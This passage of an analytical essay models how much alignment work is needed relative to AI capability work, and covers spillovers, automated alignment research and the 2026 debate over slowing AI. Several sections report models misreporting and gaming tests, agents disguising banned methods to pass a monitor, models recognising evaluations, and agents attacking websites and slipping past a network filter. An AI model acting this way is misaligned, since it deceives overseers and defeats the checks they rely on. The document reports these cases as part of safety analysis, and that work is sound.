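In the example, the difficulty ratio is 0.05 × 2, or 0.1. If the two problems had received equal work, the same lag would give a ratio of 2, and the premise would be false. The table shows the ratio for several levels of effort when capability is half finished.

| Work on friendliness per unit of work on capability | Ratio if friendliness is 25% solved | Ratio if friendliness is 2% solved |
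|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 25 |

At an effort ratio of 0.05, the premise is false only if work on friendliness is less than one-twentieth as complete as work on capability. An ordinary lag in friendliness is therefore very weak evidence against the premise, and people who reject it would have to argue that work on friendliness has barely begun.

The true effort ratio is uncertain. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from one year's papers at six conferences and journals. The list includes some safety researchers and leaves out many people at companies that publish little. If we divide by that total, every 1,000 people working on friendliness would add a little under 0.05 to the ratio. Measuring effort by computing power instead of headcount could give a different ratio. In Gan's model of competing labs, the starting ratio is 0.1.

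Counts of people also leave out much of what drives capability. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought every input mattered, with the largest effect coming from halving the fall in computing costs and the smallest from halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms. Some respondents probably misunderstood the question, given how many answered 0% or 100%.

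If they are roughly right, capability takes fewer researcher-years than its history suggests, because chips accounted for part of the progress. That raises the difficulty ratio. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2001, when he warned that plentiful computing power could make friendliness the bigger job.

AI is also changing how much gets done in a researcher-year. In September 2026, Anthropic said its measurements did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In November, according to thezvi, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A researcher-year with that help produces more than one without it, so counting them equally understates recent effort.

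The same confusion can make friendliness look easier than it is. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that in November 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of employees from developing new models to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards. If its next models behave better, the extra staff may be the reason, so the improvement wouldn't be good evidence that the problem was small.

### Whether success carries over to more capable systems

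Someone who thinks friendliness is only 2% solved can accept every good result in the system cards. They would say the results concern a preliminary problem, and that most of the work is making much more capable systems safe.

*Alignment via Generalization* argues that alignment becomes harder as systems improve because people give them tasks with goals that are harder to specify and failures that are harder to diagnose. Nobody has a general theory that connects success on the training objective with success on the intended one and provides useful guarantees. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, also said there is "no unified theory" of how AI systems come to have their own goals.

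Improvement can also be sudden. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example in which AI models became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. If a model can suddenly gain an ability that its developers did not expect, a safety method that relied on the model lacking that ability can suddenly fail.

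Anthropic's safety argument relies partly on such limits. Two of the main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without anyone noticing, and that safeguards would probably mitigate harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about. A rating of "low" can therefore come from a model with good goals, a model too weak to hide bad ones, or monitoring that catches it in time. Weakness gives no protection with an AGI, and monitoring may not either. One limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

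Outside checks of that argument have been limited so far. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but couldn't repeat its measurements. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

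Test results are also harder to interpret when a model detects that it is being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog post by thezvi, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common. The author agrees with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but expects later models to recognise tests more reliably and mention it less often. If so, the same score will be weaker evidence of alignment with each new generation.

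None of this proves that present methods will fail. Models have become much more capable since Opus 4.5, and Anthropic still rates the risk as low, so some of what developers learned still applies to newer models. The disagreement is about whether it will still apply once systems are better than their overseers at the work the overseers check.

### Measurements that would narrow the ratio

The easiest estimate to improve is the amount of work devoted to each goal. Laboratories know how many people they employ and how they use their chips, so they could publish the hours and computing power they devote to friendliness and to capability each year. They would need a common rule for counting work that serves both. Even a rough count would help, because the implied difficulty ratio changes fourfold between an effort ratio of 0.05 and one of 0.2.

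Developers could also record how much work it takes to fix the same fault in each new generation of models. Suppose it takes 10 researcher-years to bring the rate of some kind of deception below one in 10,000. If the work halves with each generation, the total will never exceed 20 researcher-years, however many generations follow. If it doubles instead, the first five generations will take 310. Halving would support the simplicity premise, while doubling would count against it unless the work needed to improve capability was growing at least as fast.

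Researchers could test whether success carries over by developing a safety method on a weak model and then applying it unchanged to a stronger one. The failures that remain would show how much of the earlier work they have to repeat. They would need models from several generations, since one successful transfer might be luck, and tests that the models can't easily recognise.

Good behaviour is hard to interpret when nobody knows whether a model has a hidden fault. One team can deliberately train a fault into a model, and a second team, which doesn't know what the fault is, can look for it. The organisers know what the fault is, so they can measure how often the searchers find it and how long they take. If searchers keep finding the faults as models improve, that would weaken the claim that people can't see models' mistakes. Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by themselves,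 so the success rate is probably an upper limit for the latter.

AI Impacts could improve its survey with little effort by asking researchers how many researcher-years it would take to build the first AGI, and how many more it would take to make that AGI meet a stated standard of safety. Giving some respondents a modest standard and others a demanding one would show how much of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "friendly". The answers would still be opinions, but they would be about the difficulty ratio.

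## Step 5: Check whether the two kinds of work can be separated

In the two-project model, 50 people work on friendliness, 1,000 work on AGI, and neither group can use the other's results. Real research overlaps more. Safety researchers may discover something that also makes AI more capable, which brings the deadline closer, and they may need systems that capabilities researchers build. Some safety work may be impossible to start until systems close to AGI exist, however many people are ready to do it.

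### Friendliness work that speeds up AGI

Wei Dai objected on LessWrong to encouraging open research on Friendly AI, arguing that it would make somebody more likely to build an unfriendly AI first. That would prevent other routes to a good future, such as running detailed copies of human brains on computers or raising human intelligence, then leaving the problem to those better minds.

The participant arguing with Dai accepted that the research might raise the danger over any given number of years. But he thought it lowered the chance that nobody would ever solve friendliness from about 97% to about 95%, and he wanted to improve the odds however small they were. Dai replied that if direct success is so unlikely, people should think harder about how the research affects the other routes. He seems right, because even a little overlooked harm to those routes could cancel an estimated gain of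 two percentage points.

Dai gave no figure for the overlap, but we can add one to the model. Suppose each year of a friendliness researcher's work also does a share *s* of a year's work on AGI. AGI research then advances by *a* + *sf* researcher-years a year, and friendliness is in time if *F*/*f* ≤ *A*/(*a* + *sf*). Solving for *f* gives the number of friendliness researchers needed:

*f* = (*F*/*A*)*a* / (1 − *sF*/*A*).

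In the easy case, where the difficulty ratio is 0.1, even a large overlap has little effect. If the overlap *s* is 0.5, the number of people needed rises from 100 to about 105, and AGI arrives about a year and a half sooner. In the hard case, where the ratio is 3, an overlap of only 0.2 raises the number from 3,000 to 7,500. The work of those 7,500 people also speeds up AGI, so both projects finish in year 12 instead of year 30.

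If *s* is a third or more in the hard case, no number of friendliness researchers is enough to solve friendliness before AGI is built. Each one completes 1/90,000 of the friendliness problem in a year and, when *s* is a third, 1/90,000 of the capability problem too. The friendliness staff therefore advance both projects equally, and the work of the 1,000 AGI researchers means AGI is finished first. If *s* were above a third, AGI would come first even with no AGI researchers. At 0.4, the 50 friendliness researchers would unintentionally do 20 researcher-years of AGI work a year and complete an AGI in 1,500 years, 300 years before they solved friendliness. To avoid this, they would have to keep their results secret or choose projects with less overlap.

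So Dai's objection is strongest for people who agree with him that friendliness is the much harder problem. People who accept the simplicity premise can mostly ignore his objection.

It is also a weaker argument against hiring one more person. In the hard case with *s* at 0.5, a 51st friendliness researcher brings AGI forward by about five days and friendliness by about 35 years. But friendliness still arrives more than 1,700 years late, so if a late solution is worthless, the hire only makes AGI arrive about five days sooner, with no benefit.

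### The dispute about human feedback

The usual modern example of this overlap is training from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Christiano, Legg and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, were among those who published an early version in 2017. It offered a way to give an AI a goal that people can recognise but can't write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn language models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions, including ChatGPT. In one of its tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

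Critics complain that safety researchers thereby gave AI companies their first mass-market product, and that the money it attracted brought AGI closer. Christiano has defended the work, arguing that companies would soon have found this method or a similar one anyway, and that holding it back would have hidden how capable the models already were, leading to a more sudden jump later. He also thinks researchers had to get the simple method working before they could study the problems it doesn't solve.

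If companies would have found the method anyway, the spillover is limited but not zero, because the safety researchers still saved them the work of developing it. Suppose that work would have taken the AGI field 20 researcher-years. With 1,000 people, that is about a week, so AGI comes about a week sooner. A successful product could have a far larger effect. If it draws another 500 people into the field, AGI arrives in 20 years instead of 30. Most of the disagreement is therefore about investment and whether it would have come soon anyway.

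The critics and defenders also disagree about how much friendliness the method produced. Raters reward answers that look good to them, so the method helps only as far as they can tell good answers from bad ones. If a researcher-year of this work does half a year's work on each problem, every useful year of friendliness work also adds a year of work on general intelligence, an overlap of 1. In the easy case, that is still tolerable, though it raises the number of full-time equivalents needed to 111. In the hard case, friendliness work of this kind could never catch up.

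### AGI work that helps friendliness

Spillover in the other direction makes the problem easier. If each AGI researcher's year of work also does a share *r* of a year's work on friendliness, the friendliness project gets *f* + *ra* researcher-years a year. It finishes in time when

*f*/*a* + *r* ≥ *F*/*A*.

In the easy case, the current 50 friendliness researchers are enough if *r* is 0.05. If *r* is 0.1, the AGI field solves friendliness as a by-product, even with nobody working on it full time, so there is no need to hire friendliness researchers or slow AGI.

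The hard case would need an *r* of nearly 3, meaning that an AGI researcher does almost three times as much for friendliness as someone who works only on friendliness. That is hard to believe unless the AGI researchers are building machines that do the friendliness work. Without such machines, by-products can replace both policies only if friendliness is no bigger a problem than capability. Anyone who relies on by-products to avoid a slowdown is therefore also relying on the simplicity premise.

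Slowing AGI doesn't increase *r*. If half the AGI researchers leave, the by-products arrive half as fast too, so the delay helps only the people working directly on friendliness.

With spillover in both directions, the number of friendliness researchers needed is (*F*/*A* − *r*)*a* / (1 − *sF*/*A*), as long as *sF*/*A* is below 1. For a field of 1,000 AGI researchers, that gives:

| Difficulty ratio | Share of friendliness work that also advances AGI (*s*) | Share of AGI work that also advances friendliness (*r*) | Friendliness researchers needed |
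|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | about 105 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | about 53 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6,250 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | no number is enough |

Nobody has measured either share, and both surely vary from project to project. Work on explaining a model's decisions probably has a different *s* from work on making it follow instructions, so funders can change the average by choosing what to support.

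### Whether alignment depends on frontier systems

Some people think *r* is so large that slowing AGI would be pointless. *Against racing to AGI* presents their case before replying to it. They argue that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weak systems often don't carry over to strong ones, and that capable systems can do alignment research themselves. If alignment progress comes mostly from progress in frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, then slowing AGI slows alignment by about as much.

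This argument confuses the capability a system has reached with the speed of reaching it. Suppose that in the easy case the friendliness work divides equally among ten levels of capability, with 300 researcher-years for each, and that nobody can start on a level before a system reaches it. If the AGI field climbs one level every three years, 50 friendliness researchers complete only 150 of the 300 researcher-years before the next level arrives. If the field took six years per level, they would keep up.

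That slower climb adds 30 years in total. If the AGI field instead spent all 30 in a single halt at the first level, the friendliness researchers would finish that level's work in six years, have nothing to study for 27, and then fall behind again at every later level. So if alignment depends on frontier systems, there is good reason not to stop too early, but also to climb more slowly rather than faster.

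*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing leaves less time to study each generation of systems. It also replies that much safety research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous. Such tests are of little use to a developer who can't stop when a system fails one. Some friendliness work is therefore more useful if people are able to slow AGI, which is another reason the two policies are hard to separate.

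The paper also points out that better AI can do little to speed up a treaty between China and the United States, or a law that keeps AGI away from people who would misuse it. It concedes that language models can help people deliberate about politics, but not that technical progress would be enough. The dangers that such a treaty or law would address fall outside the four-step argument, but they matter to anyone choosing a policy on AGI as a whole.

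AGI developers also may not use their systems for safety, and an AI that could do alignment research adds nothing to *r* while it is used for something else. The paper notes that OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher but disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and that it reportedly broke a promise to give the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured.

### AI systems that do alignment research

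In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* examined whether AI models, which already help develop their successors, could give alignment researchers as much help. A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner first titled their paper on it *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the title later became the more cautious *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

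The experiment covered ten faults, including deception, vulnerability to prompt injection, and flattering users by agreeing with them. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small, freely available model. They read a survey of earlier research, then proposed a training method and wrote it up. A separate monitor checked their code. Each method was used to train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents then saw its score on a shared leaderboard and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

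A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untreated model's result and a perfect one. For example, raising a result from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents combined several tests with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any one result did not improve. The rules also banned copying behaviour from a stronger model, using test data, and noticeably damaging the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

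According to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026), the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untreated model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and it mostly held up in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

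The study also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, compared with $150 for a researcher.

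In a second test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already had some training relevant to alignment. Still, people who hope each generation of AI will align the next need results like this.

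A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but some agents disguised a banned plan so that it would pass review. None of the study's best reported methods came from cheating. According to the study, an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might do better.

This is good evidence that *r* is above zero. Anthropic built Opus 4.8 as a general product, yet it could do useful alignment research cheaply. But people had already identified all ten faults and built tests for them. The paper says that new or rare faults may have no tests, and that harder ones may appear only when an AI works for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow. It says alignment may then improve more slowly than capability.

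Suppose AI takes over three-quarters of the friendliness work in the easy case and does it almost instantly. The remaining 750 researcher-years would take 50 people 15 years, which is half the time available if AGI is 30 years away. But if the same AI systems speed up capability research so much that AGI arrives in three years, the friendliness work finishes 12 years late. Automation can therefore do most of the friendliness work and still leave people further behind, because the outcome depends on how fast they finish the part that AI can't do.

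### Alignment research that is hard to check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this remaining part is especially large in alignment. Irving co-authored the paper, which comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Capability researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, but alignment researchers can't safely release a powerful system to find out whether it is aligned. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well these indicate alignment.

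People are unreliable at such judgments. An AI trained to win their approval will learn to produce work that looks right to them, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models already misreport their work. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. People can easily catch many such errors now, but they may not be able to when judging whether a new system is safe.

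Many correct results can still be misleading if they share a weakness. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about one in 3,000. If all five depend on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as one in five. Copies of one AI model have the same training and are likely to share assumptions, so a thousand of their papers may be worth much less than a thousand papers by different people.

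This argument doesn't assume that the AI has a hidden aim. It also doesn't show that automated research will fail. Human research has the same faults to a lesser degree, and Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways to train AI to do better at tasks that people can't judge, though both remain open problems.

A much older argument on LessWrong is more hopeful. One participant reasoned that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in under 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs of roughly human ability, running 1,200 times as fast, should manage it in under a month. Fifty people working for 50 years do 2,500 researcher-years of work, while 500 such AIs would do 50,000 in a month. Dai answered that finishing so quickly leaves almost no time for human supervision. If people had to do 1% of the 2,500 researcher-years themselves to check the rest, 50 of them would need six months.

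### Work that has to wait

If later tools will be so much better, there may be little point in doing friendliness research early. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument about the Singularity Institute in a call and emails with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). They also discussed whether the first AGI would act on its own or only give advice, as a map program does. Karnofsky expected it to only give advice, and he thought the institute's research would be irrelevant to that kind of AGI.

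He compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He argued that if knowledge won't be useful until people can build an AGI, somebody will probably have a specialised AI by then that can produce the same knowledge far more efficiently, for example one that does only philosophy, at a superhuman level. Amodei, who was also on the call, doubted that the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI would apply at all to what actually happened.

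Tallinn accepted that better tools might overtake the institute's work but said that people shouldn't just assume they would. He put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster above 10%, and compared himself to someone with a terminal illness who can't wait for the ideal time to look for a cure. He also gave at least a 10% chance that somebody would build an AGI within 20 years. Karnofsky didn't dispute that figure. He had called AGI "far" in the future because he thought many other inventions would come first, however few years they took.

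The August experiment suggests that Karnofsky was partly right. An AI tool did produce in hours what takes researchers much longer, although it was a general language model rather than a specialised one. But it relied heavily on earlier work. Nearly all of the agents' methods for reducing flattery built on an idea published in 2023. Without the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though each figure comes from a single run, so the exact difference means little. People had also written the tests that the agents used to measure their progress. Early work may therefore be most useful as something for later tools to build on.

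Some safety work can also be finished ahead of time. Enrico Fermi had the idea of control rods before he built the first nuclear reactor, and they worked. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant replied that turning the idea into a working rod was probably more than 99% of the labour. An AGI safety researcher in the same discussion wouldn't have been surprised if 90% of the useful hours in AGI safety had to wait until the last moment, but he hoped to do much of the conceptual work sooner, because it can take many years even if it needs few people. Fox and Sotala's plan to fit safety measures to a messy first AGI also can't be finished until that AGI's design exists.

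This late-stage safety work, like a late peak in the safety tax, can require a slowdown even if the simplicity premise is true. Suppose that in the easy case 2,400 of the 3,000 researcher-years can be done at any time, but the other 600 can't start until systems are on the verge of AGI. Suppose also that 200 people work on friendliness, twice as many as the basic model requires. They finish the early work in 12 years, then wait until the late-stage work becomes possible. That work takes them three years, so AGI developers who could otherwise finish have to hold off for three years.

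If 90% of the work has to wait, the hold lasts 13 and a half years. Hiring more people shortens it. In the first example, 600 people would finish the 600 researcher-years of work in one year. If all 1,000 AGI researchers joined the original 200 during the hold and were equally good at the work, they would finish the same work in six months. But that would fit poorly with the argument that people should add safety researchers instead of slowing AGI, because the added researchers would come from the slowdown.

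Better tools would also shorten the hold. If AI made the 200 people ten times as fast, they would finish in less than four months. If it sped up only 480 of the 600 researcher-years, they would need about ten months, mostly for the other 120.

All of this assumes that developers know when to stop. If they stop too early, the systems needed for the late-stage work don't exist yet, and researchers use up the pause waiting for them. If capability jumps suddenly, as it sometimes has, developers may go straight from a system too weak to study to one that is too dangerous.

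## Step 6: Compare adding people with slowing AGI

People argued for either adding people or slowing AGI long before AI companies took their present form, and in 2026 some of those companies tried both. Some of the arguments depend on how hard it is to make AI friendly, and others on whether anyone can carry out the policy.

### Early advice

Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, once held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, which had helped fund his OpenCog project. In a 2010 essay carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he attacked what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that building an advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

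Goertzel couldn't find a full argument for the idea, so he put one together. Its premises are that a random mind would probably be unfriendly, that human values are fragile, and that an AGI would probably improve itself very fast once it passed a certain level. He found the first reasonably plausible and doubted the others.

Goertzel didn't think friendliness was simple, however. He doubted that anybody could build a provably safe AGI without using an impractical amount of computing power. He wanted researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study their ethics. People could then decide what to do next, and he listed a pause as one possibility. This policy makes sense if early systems are fairly harmless and people can learn enough from them about later ones. It doesn't need the simplicity premise, because Goertzel rejected the idea that an AGI without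 a proof of safety is a likely disaster.

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, Muehlhauser and Wang (2012) debated nearly the opposite advice. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, and his colleague Anna Salamon wanted the world to speed up safety research and slow down capability research, so that a safe AGI would come first. Muehlhauser conceded that friendly AI looked impossible at the time, but said problems often look that way until someone has a few key insights. Since almost all the resources were going to capability, he thought people should change the speed of both kinds of research. This advice follows from the deadline and doesn't require an estimate of the difficulty ratio, as long as people can make both changes.

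Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, rejected both halves of the advice. He expected an AGI's goals to keep changing with its experience, so people would have to make it safe mainly by educating it, as they do with children. Nobody can work out how to educate a mind they don't know how to build. If he is right, most friendliness work belongs late in AGI development, so extra researchers would have little to do yet. Muehlhauser replied that several problems, such as finding out what humans want, could be studied without an AGI.

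Wang's view of education doesn't support going ahead at full speed, though, because late-stage work is a reason to pause at the end. A commenter under the dialogue pointed out that Wang had given a reason not to fund safety research but none to keep funding capability research. Wang argued that nobody had good enough evidence to ask other scientists to slow down, and that banning research over imaginary risks does as much damage as risky research. Muehlhauser asked whether he would say the same about research to make bird flu deadlier to humans.

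By 2013 the institute had become MIRI and had decided to do the technical work itself. In the conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said that civilisation didn't seem to be handling friendliness, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had little hope that handing its results to a careless project decades later would work. He thought the project that used them would need to have worked with far more concern for safety from the beginning.

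Jacob Steinhardt, who took part in the conversation, saw a trade-off between technical work and outreach. The more technical work safety researchers do, the later in a project they can add safety, while building it in from the start takes the least technical work but much more outreach. A small safety staff is therefore enough only if AGI developers cooperate, and slowing AGI needs their cooperation too. MIRI could avoid relying on other developers by building AGI itself, but then it would face Legg's objection that a small, careful group is unlikely to finish first. MIRI's strategy was to work on a hard problem with a small staff without slowing AGI, so even on MIRI's own assumptions, the work would probably have been finished too late.

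### The case for slowing

MIRI later came to believe that AI development should stop until somebody has solved alignment. According to *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, slowing AGI also became far more popular among people worried about it after an essay by Katja Grace.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, wrote that these people were willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence but thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade anyone to wait. She found this inconsistent, since it's far from obvious that persuading people to wait is harder. She was less sure whether any particular attempt to slow AI was a good idea, but tentatively thought so.

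People have held back many valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also mostly refrained from cloning humans, apparently without an explicit agreement. These cases show that people can resist a profitable technology, but they are less reassuring about AGI. When someone in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities could imprison him afterwards, but a single violation with AGI may be fatal.

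The usual reply is that AGI is an arms race that nobody can risk losing. Grace tested this with a simple game in which two developers each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a developer who builds alone takes 10 units from the other if the world survives. But if either builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which both lose 10 units instead.

If the other developer waits, building is worth 9 − 20*p* on average and waiting is worth 0. If the other developer builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and waiting is worth −10. So both will build if *p* is below 45%, and neither will if it is above 90%. In between, each does best by copying the other. Grace worked through the case where *p* is 50%. Two developers who trust each other can then both wait, but two who don't will both build.

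Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, but the game connects how hard it is to make AI friendly with how practicable a slowdown is. The chance of disaster is higher when friendliness is far from finished, so developers have less to gain by racing when a slowdown is most needed. But developers act on their own estimates of the risk. One who puts the chance of disaster at 10% will build AGI regardless of what others do, even if the true figure is 95%.

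Grace also tried a more detailed model with a rival who puts all its effort into speed. In one example, the careful developer should still work only on safety and give up any chance of winning, because half of its safety work also helps the rival and makes the rival's eventual AGI much safer. This holds even though a misaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom in that example. In other settings, racing is better, and Grace argues that intuition is a poor guide to which setting we are in.

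### Objections to slowing

One practical objection is that the most careful developers would stop first. Grace herself later summarised the worry in Time, writing that if a safer lab pauses, the future may be in the hands of a more reckless one. A badly written law could have the same effect, for example if it covered companies that admit to building AGI but not those that call their systems tools.

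The objection is strongest if friendliness is hard enough that careless developers would fail but careful ones would succeed. If it's so easy that even a reckless developer would manage it, the careful developer's lead isn't worth protecting. If it's so hard that the careful developer would fail too, the lead is worth little, a point Grace makes about racing to be first.

Another objection is that developers could make a sudden jump when a halt ends, because chips keep improving during the halt and the methods for using them may too. Grace allows that going fast now may be safer if it forces slower progress later, but she thinks the argument could go either way.

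Finally, slowing may achieve too little. Yudkowsky has argued that if the most cautious companies held back, another would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replies that even a year is valuable, because safety research continues, international relations change, and the public may come to support a longer delay.

### A draft treaty

In late 2025, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signatories.

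In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to put such a ban into practice. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train an AI using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as many. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building.

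The draft also restricts research, partly because better methods would otherwise make the limit ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, five years of unrestricted research would reduce them by a factor of 243, and a training run just under the limit could produce a system that would have taken about 2.4 × 10^26 operations five years earlier. Some improvements also arrive all at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is estimated to have cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

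The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think alignment is probably hard, but their case for a long halt rests more on uncertainty about how hard it is. Five years might reduce the danger substantially or might not be enough, and leaders who have prepared for a long halt can end it early. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only under conditions such as a strong alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years. The treaty would therefore still require adding people to build that field during the halt.

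Scher and colleagues want to stop advancing AI before it can automate AI research. Stopping that early would also delay any friendliness work that needs more advanced systems. They accept this delay because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and because a system that already exists is much harder to control than one that nobody has trained. Their policy is justified if most of the remaining friendliness work can be done on systems like today's.

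They acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such a treaty and suggest adopting it in stages.

### Slowing in practice in 2026

Calls to slow AI then spread to the companies themselves. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and other senior executives among the signers. A day later the blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

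*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the employees wanted the tools to slow down if it ever became necessary, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. This shows very little about how hard they think friendliness is, because someone who thinks it's probably easy may still want the option to slow down. They also acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

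Some companies nevertheless did so for short periods. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

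In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered training and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that slipped past a network filter during training, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Pauses like these make sense if a company has found a particular fault it can fix in weeks, but they are much too short to help if the whole method is wrong.

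In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for more time than that. He said he changed his mind in September because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, and believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore assumes that the problem is of moderate size and that researchers couldn't work on much of it until models improved. His policy follows if he is right about the size,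 but he doesn't base his belief about the extra year or two on an estimate of the remaining work.

Amodei proposed three steps. Every leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as an employee. Companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits. Democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to letting evaluators in, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would limit misuse, but it wouldn't delay the first AGI, which could do harm inside the company that built it.

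Others rejected a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied the industry didn't need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes China's *Global Times*, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

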